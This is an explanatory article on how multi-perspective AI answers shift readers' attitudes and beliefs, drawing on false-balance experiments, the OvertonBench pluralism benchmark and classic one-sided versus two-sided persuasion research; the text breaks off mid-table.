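# How multi-perspective AI answers change what users believe

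## What a multi-perspective answer is and how its effect is measured

A multi-perspective answer is a reply from an AI model that sets out two or more positions on a question. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether their city should change its voting system, the reply gives the case for, the case against and perhaps a third option. Voter guides and encyclopedias have presented questions this way for generations, and psychologists were comparing the effects of one-sided and two-sided messages on American soldiers in the 1940s. The size of the audience is new. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using conversational chatbots at hundreds of millions a week, so a few companies now decide, through training, how a large number of people encounter the arguments on public questions.

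Finding out how a multi-perspective answer affects readers takes experiments on them, because its effect is a separate question from whether it looks fair.

### One question, five answers

Suppose a user asks, "Should our city adopt ranked-choice voting?" Under that system, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority of the ballots still being counted. Here are five short answers, invented for illustration.

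1. One-sided: "Yes. Voters can put a minor candidate first with less risk of helping the one they like least, and the winner needs a majority of the ballots still in the count."
2. Non-refutational two-sided: the same text, followed by "Critics point out that the ballot takes longer to fill in, and that it drops out of the count once every candidate ranked on it has lost. Even so, the city should adopt the system."
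3. Refutational two-sided: the same text and the same criticisms, followed by "But most voters who have used the system tell pollsters that they found it easy, and in an ordinary election a vote for a losing candidate has no further say either. The city should adopt it."
4. An even list with no advocate: "Supporters say that voters can back a minor candidate more safely and that the winner needs a majority of the remaining ballots. Opponents say that the ballot takes longer to fill in and can drop out of the count. Others would keep the present ballot and hold a separate runoff between the top two."
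5. A list with a weight-of-evidence statement: the same list, followed by "Election records show clearly that some ballots drop out before the last round. Studies of the effect on turnout disagree. How much a simple ballot matters compared with a wider choice depends on what the city values."

The last four all count as multi-perspective answers, even though only two of them recommend a policy.

The refutational answer is easy to mistake for a balanced one. It gives two of the critics' points, in wording that a critic would probably accept, but it replies to both and leaves the supporters' two points unchallenged. Without the "Yes" and the final sentence, nothing in the text would look like advocacy, yet a reader who followed the argument would still end up in favour of the change. A quick way to spot this is to check whose arguments get answered. A lopsided result doesn't prove bad faith,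 since sometimes one side's argument rests on a mistake. Leaving that mistake uncorrected would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when they aren't.

The even list is not neutral either, even though nobody in it argues. Including the third position, the separate runoff, makes the supporters' second argument somewhat less persuasive, because a runoff between two candidates also produces a majority winner. Whoever trains the model or writes its instructions influences such choices, whether they mean to or not.

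### Why developers want answers of this kind

OpenAI sets out its reasons in the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) described forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and told the model never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or the omission of viewpoints. It asked for the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept the position and how well the evidence supports it. On most moral questions, the model was to give context without taking a stance. Under the current edition, dated 29 October 2026, the model can take a side when a user asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to Constantin (2026) in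 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Constantin also notes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. One of the five values is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the revision may matter less than it sounds.

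A rule of this kind is hard to apply to the voting question, because "Should our city adopt it?" could be a request for a verdict or for the considerations, and the model has to guess which.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly asks for balanced information on contested political questions and restraint in volunteering opinions. The US government has also given developers a commercial motive for balance. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers who sell to agencies may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to federal purchasing, not to public chatbots,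 but a company that sells to both markets has an obvious reason to train for both at once.

Developers test for even-handedness mostly by examining the text of the answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic written from different political perspectives, so that graders can see whether a loaded question gets a slanted reply. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that three of its Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on its own even-handedness test. That figure comes secondhand from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run site. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs or a margin of error for the score. It ran its own check with 36 pairs of mirror-image requests, and an outside model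 judged two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Both results suggest that the models treat opposite requests alike, but neither test measured whether the answers changed readers' opinions.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls an answer neutral when as many people as possible on each side would agree that it fairly includes their perspective, and when the two sides approve at the same rate. An answer about ranked-choice voting does well if 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents approve of it. It fails if the figures are 95% and 60%, even though the average approval is nearly as high. Stray rejects training a model to have no effect on what people believe, because that model would lie to stop people from changing their minds. An informative answer should change the mind of a reader who was wrong about something.

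Even when readers on both sides approve of an answer equally, they can come away from it with the same false belief. Ghosh and colleagues found that researchers mostly use automated metrics or expert annotation, not readers' responses, to evaluate AI systems that present several viewpoints. Persuasion research routinely measures readers' responses, which is a reason to borrow its methods.

### Four things that can change

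"Did it change their mind?" runs together several questions, and an experiment has to ask them separately.

| Outcome | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Attitude: how far someone favours or opposes something | "How far do you favour ranked-choice voting for your city, from 0 to 100?" |
| Belief: what someone takes to be true | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the change would raise turnout?" |
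| Knowledge: what someone can correctly report | "What happens to a ballot once every candidate ranked on it has lost?" |
| Trust: how far someone would rely on the source | "How far would you rely on this assistant for another question about local politics?" |

Belief and knowledge overlap because knowing something involves believing it. They differ in practice because a researcher can mark an answer to a knowledge question right or wrong, but can't yet do that for the turnout question.

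These outcomes often change independently. A supporter might learn from the fifth answer that ballots can drop out of the count and lower her estimate that the winner will have majority support among everyone who voted. Her knowledge and belief have changed, but she might favour the reform exactly as much as before because she cares about being able to vote for a small party. Another reader might learn nothing new from the second answer but trust the assistant more for admitting the drawbacks, so only trust changes. A researcher who measured only attitude would record no effect on either reader.

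### The basic experiment

In the standard design, each participant states a position on the 0–100 scale before reading anything. A computer then randomly assigns participants to groups. One group reads the one-sided answer, another reads the even list, and so on. A control group reads something irrelevant, such as an answer about composting. Everyone then gives a second rating, and the better studies collect a third some weeks later.

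Random assignment is the most important part of measuring the effect. If users picked the kind of answer they liked, readers of the even list might differ from readers of the one-sided answer in education or stubbornness, and those differences could explain any gap in the ratings. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start except for chance differences, and statistical methods can estimate how large those are likely to be. The control group accounts for changes in ratings that the answers didn't cause, as when people reconsider, hear the news, or answer less carefully the second time.

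In an invented example, readers of the one-sided answer move from an average rating of 50 to 58, while the control group moves from 50 to 51. The estimated effect of the answer is the difference between these changes, 8 − 1 = 7 points. Four weeks later, the first group averages 54 and the control group still averages 51, so the remaining effect is 3 points, less than half the immediate effect. However, some participants don't return for the delayed rating, and if annoyed participants in one group are the most likely to drop out, the groups are no longer comparable.

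Researchers collect a first rating because it lets them use fewer participants, although random assignment already makes it fair to compare the groups' second ratings alone. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the second, so 360 readers give about the same precision as 1,000 would without the adjustment. The first rating also shows who changed their mind and in which direction, which matters when an answer pushes supporters one way and opponents the other and the average doesn't change. The drawback is that some people will stick to their first rating to be consistent.

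The meaning of a result depends on what is being compared, and readers of this literature often overlook this. Compared with the control group, the one-sided answer has an effect of 7 points. Suppose the refutational answer has an effect of 8. A study that compares the two answers directly will report a difference of 1 point, but that doesn't mean that neither has much effect. Most research on message design makes this kind of direct comparison. A small difference in these studies means that the choice between the two formats matters little, but it doesn't show how much either one persuades.

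For the same reason, it helps to compare answers that differ in only one ingredient. The second and third answers above differ only in the rebuttal and, unavoidably, in length. The third and fourth differ in whether there is an advocate, whether there is a rebuttal, and how many positions appear, so if their effects differed, it would be hard to tell why.

### Effect sizes, and what they come to in points

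Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common measure. One such measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual ratings spread around the average). Another, r, is the correlation between which answer a person read and the rating they gave. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

For two groups of equal size each can be worked out from the other. Code the groups as 0 and 1, and the correlation comes to r = d/√(d² + 4). Solving for d gives

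d = 2r/√(1 − r²).

If r = 0.10, then d = 0.20/√0.99, or about 0.20. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is 0.20 × 25 = 5 points, the difference between an average rating of 50 and one of 55. This difference is hard to see in individuals. If we pick one reader at random from each group, the reader from the higher-scoring group will give the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. When r is small, multiplying it by 50 gives the approximate difference in points on this scale.

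The standard deviation of 25 points is a convention. The actual figure may be smaller on a dull local matter, where opinions may bunch in the middle, and can go well above 30 on a bitterly divided issue, where many people are near 0 and many near 100. The same r therefore corresponds to fewer points on the first kind of question and more on the second. Using 25 throughout keeps results comparable but introduces some error on any particular question.

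Every estimate also needs a range, and two kinds are often confused. A 95% confidence interval around the average of many studies shows where the true average plausibly lies. A 95% prediction interval shows where the effect in the next similar study is likely to fall. As studies accumulate, the confidence interval narrows toward zero width, but the prediction interval doesn't, because real effects differ by topic, audience and wording.

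A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. In an invented example, twenty studies find that one format beats another by 5 points on average, with a standard error of 1 point (the uncertainty in that average). The confidence interval runs from about 3 to 7, so the average advantage is almost certainly real. But the true effects also vary between studies, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The prediction interval accounts for both this variation and the uncertainty in the average. It is 5 ± 2.10 × √(5² + 1²), or about −6 to 16, where 2.10 is the multiplier for twenty studies. In roughly one setting out of six, the format that is better on average would do worse.

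The prediction interval is the relevant range for someone deciding how a model should answer the voting question, because they need to predict the effect in a new case. Even that range may be too narrow, because it assumes that the new case resembles the old ones. The older persuasion experiments mostly used leaflets, speeches and advertisements written by people, so we can only infer that their results apply to a chatbot's reply, which the reader asked for and can argue with.

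## Choosing which views to include

The choice of positions in a multi-perspective answer can go wrong in two ways. The answer can include a position that the evidence doesn't support, which makes a settled matter look open, or omit one that reasonable people hold, which makes an open matter look narrower than it is. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely, because avoiding the first usually means including fewer positions and avoiding the second usually means including more.

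### Including a view that the evidence does not support

Journalists faced this problem long before AI developers did. In the best-known case, newspapers kept reporting the claim that vaccines cause autism as one side of a controversy after researchers had discredited it. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles, which presented claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided. The analysis suggested that they were less certain because they thought experts were divided. This explanation is less secure than the finding that the balanced article reduced certainty, because the researchers randomised which article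 people read and not what they believed about experts.

False balance may affect what people do as well as what they believe. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, readers of the balanced article were also less likely to say they would have their future children vaccinated.

Nobody had told these readers how many experts held each view, and when a newspaper quotes two sides, it's sensible to guess that both have some support. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether the effect persists when readers know the exact count.

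In one of Koehler's experiments, 393 people each saw a statement about economics and a table of how a panel of leading US economists had voted on it. The panel nearly all agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions at lower cost than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two, one of which was that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Some participants saw only the table. The rest also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, with labels making clear that the comments had been selected this way.

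The comments lowered the agreement people perceived on the two near-unanimous statements, even though they added nothing to what the table showed about the level of agreement. They made little difference on the divided statements. People who had read the comments were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough on the near-unanimous statements to guide government policy. Showing the table after the comments instead of before them had no detectable effect on perceived agreement.

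Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or half-liked each of ten films and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Adding an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst made people slightly worse at telling the acclaimed films from the mediocre ones, with d between 0.29 and 0.59. The effect was largest in the version that required people to rate each excerpt, and so to read it. People in that version also rated how much the critics had generally agreed, and the excerpts lowered those agreement ratings by about 1.1 standard deviations. Some of that drop may be an artefact, since a participant asked whether "the reviews" disagreed could have been thinking of the two excerpts. Still, someone who gets a paragraph for each side on every question they ask a chatbot might conclude that experts disagree about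 nearly everything. That possibility matters more for chatbots than for newspaper articles, but it is inferred from experiments on film reviews and needs to be tested with AI answers.

Koehler measured what participants thought the experts believed rather than what the participants themselves believed, and chose topics on which few participants were likely to have strong opinions. A committed supporter or opponent of vaccination may dismiss an opposing expert more easily than these participants did.

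### How far a statement about the evidence repairs the damage

The standard remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which the BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR have both recommended to their journalists. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) tested it in three experiments on climate change. People who read a contrarian argument perceived less expert consensus, even when a consensus argument accompanied it, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. This reduction disappeared among people who then read a statement about the broader expert consensus, and some of their beliefs and perceptions ended up closer to the scientific view than they would otherwise have been. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) summarizes the same work more cautiously, as showing that the statement weakened the effects.

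This looks like a contradiction of Koehler, whose participants had the best possible information about the experts and still went astray. The difference is largely one of comparison groups. Suppose that people rate expert agreement on a 0–100 scale, with these invented averages:

| What people read | Perceived expert agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 70 |
| Two opposing arguments | 60 |
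| Two opposing arguments and a statement of the evidence | 80 |
| The statement alone | 90 |

A researcher who compares the third row with the first two will correctly report that the statement repaired all the damage and added 10 points. One who compares the third row with the fourth, as Koehler did, will also correctly report that the opposing arguments still took away 10 points. The last row is plausible because a consensus statement can be persuasive by itself. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) found the effect its title describes. So a statement can bring readers back to where they started, or beyond, and still leave them short of where they would have been if the answer had left out the unsupported view.

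How the weight of evidence is conveyed matters too. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tried to convey it through the number of speakers on each side. Across three experiments, 887 people watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. In some versions three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one. The researchers found no evidence that the 5-to-1 panel reduced the harm the denier did to attitudes and intentions, even when every guest spoke. Telling viewers about false balance beforehand did help, though the participants were highly educated, mostly young, and probably better than average at using such a warning.

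In an AI answer, the closest equivalent of the lopsided panel is a list with five bullet points for one side and one for the other. The television result gives some reason to doubt that readers will infer the balance of expert opinion from such a list. A sentence such as "Nearly all researchers who study this agree that vaccines don't cause autism" is more likely to convey it. On a settled question, the safest course is to give the finding and mention the contrary claim only if the user has asked about it or has probably heard it already.

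### Leaving out a view that people hold

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal that guards against omission, called Overton pluralism. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as fit for public discussion. A single reply is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or synthesises every reasonable answer to the question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

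Almost no reply will include every view in W(x), so the useful measure is how much of W(x) it includes. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built OvertonBench, a test in which members of the public both supply the views and judge the answers. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States.

1. Each participant received three of 60 questions. Fifteen were political and the rest concerned matters such as religion, family and work. Participants wrote down their own view of each in a few sentences.
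2. They read the answers of eight AI models to the same question and rated, from 1 to 5, how fully each one represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten of the views that other participants had written.
4. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. The political questions produced between 3 and 19 groups.
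5. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. Coverage is the number of viewpoints covered divided by the number of viewpoints, and the model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across questions.

On gun control, for instance, the participants fell into six groups. An answer that satisfied only the group wanting stricter laws and a small group with a mixed position would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each group by its size, and since those two groups contained about 61% and 5% of the participants, the weighted coverage would be about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores on gun control. None of the other seven models covered any group.

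The models' overall scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 0.39. An answer that satisfied only one group per question would have scored 0.17. Taking the best of the eight answers for each group gives 0.69, so some views were missing from all of them. On the weighted scores, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that.

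On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the everyday questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used another AI model instead of human raters to score three newer systems on the political questions. Grok 4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, which suggests that coverage doesn't automatically rise as models become more capable. The AI judge ranked models much as people did overall, but it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.33, compared with 0.23 from the human ratings.

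The result that has drawn the most interest is that models with higher coverage tended to look more politically slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). This comparison covers seven models for which an earlier project, Model Slant, had collected people's judgments of whether the answers leaned toward Democrats or Republicans. A plausible explanation for the correlation is that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral because it omits everyone's actual view, while an answer that voices strong views gives readers something to object to. But with only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relation could be strongly negative, absent or positive.

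The scores also depend on how many groups the algorithm divides people into. About 60 participants answered each question, so when it found 19 groups, the average group had three members, and one person's rating could decide whether a viewpoint counted as covered. On a question about conversion therapy for gay people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only 2 of 13 groups, for a coverage of 0.15, but those two groups contained 82% of the participants. Reports that quote a coverage figure should also include the weighted one.

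Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object instead, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though each addition makes the answer longer and may annoy people who hold another view. This is true of the formula in the abstract, but in the survey, a longer answer could lower the ratings given by a group whose view now gets less room, so the score could fall.

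Their own experiment instead measured approval, asking 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Some answers gave each side one short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs. Approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average between the two sides, and was less than 10% lower than for answers that simply took the rater's side. This suggests that balance need not drive partisans away. However, the researchers split each issue into "for" and "against", whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues found an average of nearly ten groups on political questions. An answer that both sides approve of can still leave out people who want something else.

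### Coverage needs a partner

Coverage alone is easy to game, because a model could raise it by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, point out that a diverse answer can still contain viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't support. They therefore ask for evidence of validity, meaning that people hold or can defend the positions in the answer.

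Suppose that a survey about elections in the city finds five views: adopt ranked-choice voting, keep the present ballot, hold a separate runoff, let voters approve as many candidates as they like, or adopt ranked-choice voting for the council but not for the mayor. An AI answer gives four positions. Three are adopting the system, keeping the present ballot and holding a runoff. The fourth is to have the council appoint the mayor, which nobody in the survey suggested. Then

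coverage = 3/5 = 0.60 and validity = 3/4 = 0.75.

Coverage and validity are of little use separately. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's positions that people actually hold. Suppose people hold five views on a question, and an answer gives three of them plus one that nobody holds. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. Adding the two missing views raises coverage to 5/5 and validity to 5/6. If the model then adds four more invented views, coverage stays at 5/5 but validity falls to 5/10. An answer that gives only one of the five views has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 1/5.

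Researchers already train models to voice a wider range of views and check the result on OvertonBench with an AI judge, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). If developers start training directly on a coverage score, they will also need a validity score, or they'll get answers padded with invalid views.

Coverage can also change with the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a test that breaks real online discussions into separate claims and counts how many of them a model's answer includes. The models included fewer claims after the user revealed a belief. A developer who tests only with neutral questions will therefore overestimate coverage for users who reveal their beliefs.

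An answer can score 1 on both coverage and validity and still contain a falsehood, because validity in this example only requires that somebody hold the view. For example, many people in the survey might oppose ranked-choice voting because they wrongly believe it gives some voters two votes.

### Slant with no view missing

An answer could do harm even if it makes no false statements and leaves out no positions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's version. Another read a version by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers asked to write as a historian and teacher, with no political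 instruction. Two more groups read versions that GPT-4o was told to write from a liberal or a conservative perspective. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
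|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary AI summary moved opinion half as far as the deliberately liberal one. Its effect is small, since a random reader of the ordinary summary will have a more liberal opinion than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100.

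The evidence for an effect from the ordinary summary is also weaker than for the two deliberately slanted ones. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the ordinary summary in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. The experiment had no group that read nothing relevant, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o pushed people to the left or Wikipedia pushed them to the right. The researchers also deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that famous events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm attitudes about them.

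The summaries were narratives, not lists of positions, so applying the result to multi-perspective answers is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Whoever writes the paragraph for each side still chooses which facts to include and how to describe them, and counting the positions won't reveal a slant in those choices. On topics readers know little about, which people often ask chatbots about, that slant may matter as much as a missing view.

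### Sorting the question first

The two errors call for opposite remedies, so writers need to know which one they risk making. It helps to ask whether a matter is settled, whether its facts are in dispute, or whether people disagree about values. Stray and colleagues drew a similar line when they chose their issues, accepting "do you favor carbon taxes?" and rejecting "is climate change occurring?". Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped questions that called for factual recall or expertise, and used a pilot survey to remove political questions on which nearly everyone agreed. A chatbot also has to answer questions that mix these categories, which researchers can leave out.

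The following procedure sorts the claims inside a question instead of the question as a whole.

1. Split the question into the separate claims that an answer would have to make or assume.
2. For each claim, imagine two people who agree on every relevant fact. If they could still disagree about the claim, it is contested on values.
3. If they couldn't, find out what the people who study the matter conclude, from systematic reviews or surveys of experts. If nearly all of them agree, treat the claim as settled. If they are split or mostly unsure, it is contested on facts.
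4. Write each part accordingly. State a settled claim as a finding and mention how strong the agreement is. For a factual dispute, give the rival answers and the evidence behind each. For a dispute about values, give the main positions that people hold, in terms they would accept, and don't suggest that evidence could pick the winner.

"Should the government tax carbon emissions?" is a good test because it involves all three kinds of claim. It is settled that human activity is warming the climate, and Koehler cites agreement of about 97% among scientific reports and experts. It is close to settled, at least among the economists on the panel, that a tax reduces emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. There are factual disputes about how far a tax at a given rate would reduce emissions and how many jobs it would eliminate. People also disagree about values, including how much people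 today should give up for people born later and whether poorer households should pay the same rate as everyone else.

A short answer might read: "Human activity is warming the climate, and most economists think a tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules for each industry. Estimates of how far emissions would fall vary a good deal. Supporters say polluters should pay for the harm they cause. Opponents say the tax falls hardest on people who can't avoid driving or heating their homes, or that one country shouldn't bear the cost while others don't." This answer gives real reasons for opposing the tax. It leaves out the false claim that the climate isn't warming, but still includes the position of people who oppose the tax only for that reason. Sorting by position instead of by claim would have meant either leaving out the opponents or printing the falsehood.

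The procedure also shows a problem with Koehler's materials, which paired comments from real economists. In two cases, a simple "for" and "against" made economists with different concerns look like opponents on one question. The dissenter on the carbon tax called both policies ineffective and thought a sufficient worldwide tax infeasible, which is a different and more contested claim than the one about cost. The dissenter on letting taxis charge more at busy times wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." That economist seems to have accepted most of the factual case but objected to calling the result an increase in welfare, which is partly a judgment about values.

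Some claims are still hard to sort. The question "Is nuclear power safe?" combines a death rate, which researchers can estimate, with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A writer can usually separate the two, but only after noticing that "safe" covers both. The line between "nearly all agree" and "most agree" is also arbitrary. The 93% and 86% on Koehler's panel are easy cases, but 70% would be hard. And some questions of value, such as whether slavery was wrong, have an answer that almost everybody accepts. Those belong with the settled questions, even though the answer didn't come from an experiment.

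### Who decides what is reasonable

All of this depends on somebody's judgment of which views are reasonable, and there are two main camps on whose judgment it should be.

One approach is to let the public decide which views to include. Questions of value have no experts in the ordinary sense, and a list drawn up by a developer's staff will have the staff's blind spots. Poole-Dayan and colleagues favour groups based on participants' own votes because the viewpoints then come from people rather than from an external algorithm's interpretation of what they mean. Outsiders can also repeat the survey and check the result, which they can't do with a company's private guidelines.

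The other camp replies that popularity isn't evidence. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* counts an answer as reasonable if it has some evidence behind it or if many people agree with it. A falsehood would therefore count as reasonable once enough people believed it, and a well-funded campaign could persuade them. Using public opinion also requires choosing which public to measure. OvertonBench's participants all lived in the United States, and a view that is marginal there may be ordinary in India or Poland. Wu and Bodhwani found four works that measured Overton pluralism against a population as a whole and none that did so by country or subgroup. A company that used the existing scores worldwide would be applying one country's Overton window to everyone.

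Developers already decide which views to include, and *POW* (2025) tries to measure which positions their models will express. It has models adopt political personas and write essays on 62 propositions from a well-known political quiz, then calculates how much of the political map the essays cover. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec compromises between the two camps by basing the attention a view gets on both public acceptance and evidence, but it leaves open what to do when acceptance and evidence conflict.

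Much of the disagreement over whether to rely on expert evidence or public surveys goes away if developers first sort claims into fact and value. Expert evidence is the better guide to claims of fact, and surveys are the better guide to which values people hold. But the sorting can be as contentious as the claims themselves. Some opponents of abortion regard the moral status of an embryo as a matter of fact that biology has settled, while most of the other side regards it as a question of value. A developer who puts the claim in either category has taken a side in part of the dispute. Publishing the list of claims and their categories would at least let outsiders see where that happened and argue about it.

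## Deciding whether to rebut the opposing arguments

An answer can include every reasonable position and still favour one, because the writer also chooses which arguments to rebut. Most of the evidence about rebuttals comes from research on "sidedness", which compares one-sided messages with two-sided ones. The messages argue for something, such as a policy or a product, and researchers measure how far the audience moves toward it. Developers who want to avoid persuading people by accident can use this research to learn which format persuades best.

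### The wartime experiment

In *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported how American soldiers reacted to Army films and broadcasts. One experiment, in April 1945, compared two radio programmes to study the effect of presenting one side of an argument or both. Schramm (1960) reprinted it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

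In both programmes a commentator argued that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The first ran for 15 minutes and gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances involved and the size of the Japanese army. The second repeated all of that and spent four more minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. The commentator granted these advantages instead of disputing them and argued that the job would be hard anyway, so the second programme was closer to a non-refutational message than to a refutational one.

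The soldiers first filled in what they took to be a general War Department survey. A week later, eight platoons heard one programme, eight heard the other and eight heard neither, and all of them estimated the length of the war again on a form with a different stated purpose. For each group, the psychologists took the percentage of men who raised their estimate by at least six months and subtracted the percentage who lowered it. They then subtracted the same figure for the control group. The results for the 625 men were:

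| Soldiers | One side (net % moving to a longer estimate) | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Expected less than two years of war | 36 | 48 |
| Expected two years or more | 52 | 23 |
| Did not graduate from high school | 46 | 31 |
| Graduated from high school | 35 | 49 |

The two programmes had almost the same effect overall, because about three in four men initially disagreed with the commentator. In a summary published in June 1949, the Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, concluded that the best format depends on the audience's existing views and intellectual ability.

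The evidence for the first half of that lesson is thin. Graduates who already agreed with the commentator moved more after hearing both sides (54%) than after hearing one (39%), so the reversal in the table came entirely from non-graduates who already agreed. They moved 64% after hearing one side and −3% after hearing both, but there were probably fewer than 30 of them per programme. Hovland and colleagues calculated that sampling error would produce so large a gap less than one time in 100. That calculation treats the men as separate individuals, although the psychologists had assigned whole platoons, whose members talk to one another. The non-graduates who agreed also already expected at least two years of war, so a longer estimate didn't mean that they agreed with the commentator more.

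Listeners seemed to mind an omission more when a programme presented both sides. Neither the one-sided nor the two-sided programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, which was in the news that week. Among men who heard both sides, 23% named Soviet help as a missing topic, compared with 13% of those who heard one side. Among men who expected a short war and were counting on the Soviets, 37% of those who heard the two-sided programme thought it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% of those who heard the one-sided programme. Listeners apparently expected a commentator who seemed to be covering everything to be more complete, and readers may expect the same of a multi-perspective answer.

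Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after Germany. Both programmes had therefore made soldiers' beliefs less accurate, even though both counted as successes by the usual measure in this research.

### Separating a mention from a rebuttal

Some researchers, including Hovland, used two-sided messages that granted the opposing points (non-refutational), while others used messages that argued against them (refutational). *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale et al., 1990) compared both kinds with one-sided messages. Refutational messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then non-refutational ones. This order was consistent across the 17 different messages tested. An experiment with only one message per format could not have shown whether the format or the particular wording made the difference.

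Allen's 1991 review of the literature, *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, arrived at the same order. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, then published a larger meta-analysis in 1999 and reported its averages again in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002):

| Format, compared with a one-sided message | Studies | Average r | Points on a 0–100 scale |
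|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational two-sided | 42 | 0.08 | about 4 more |
| Non-refutational two-sided | 65 | −0.05 | about 2.5 fewer |

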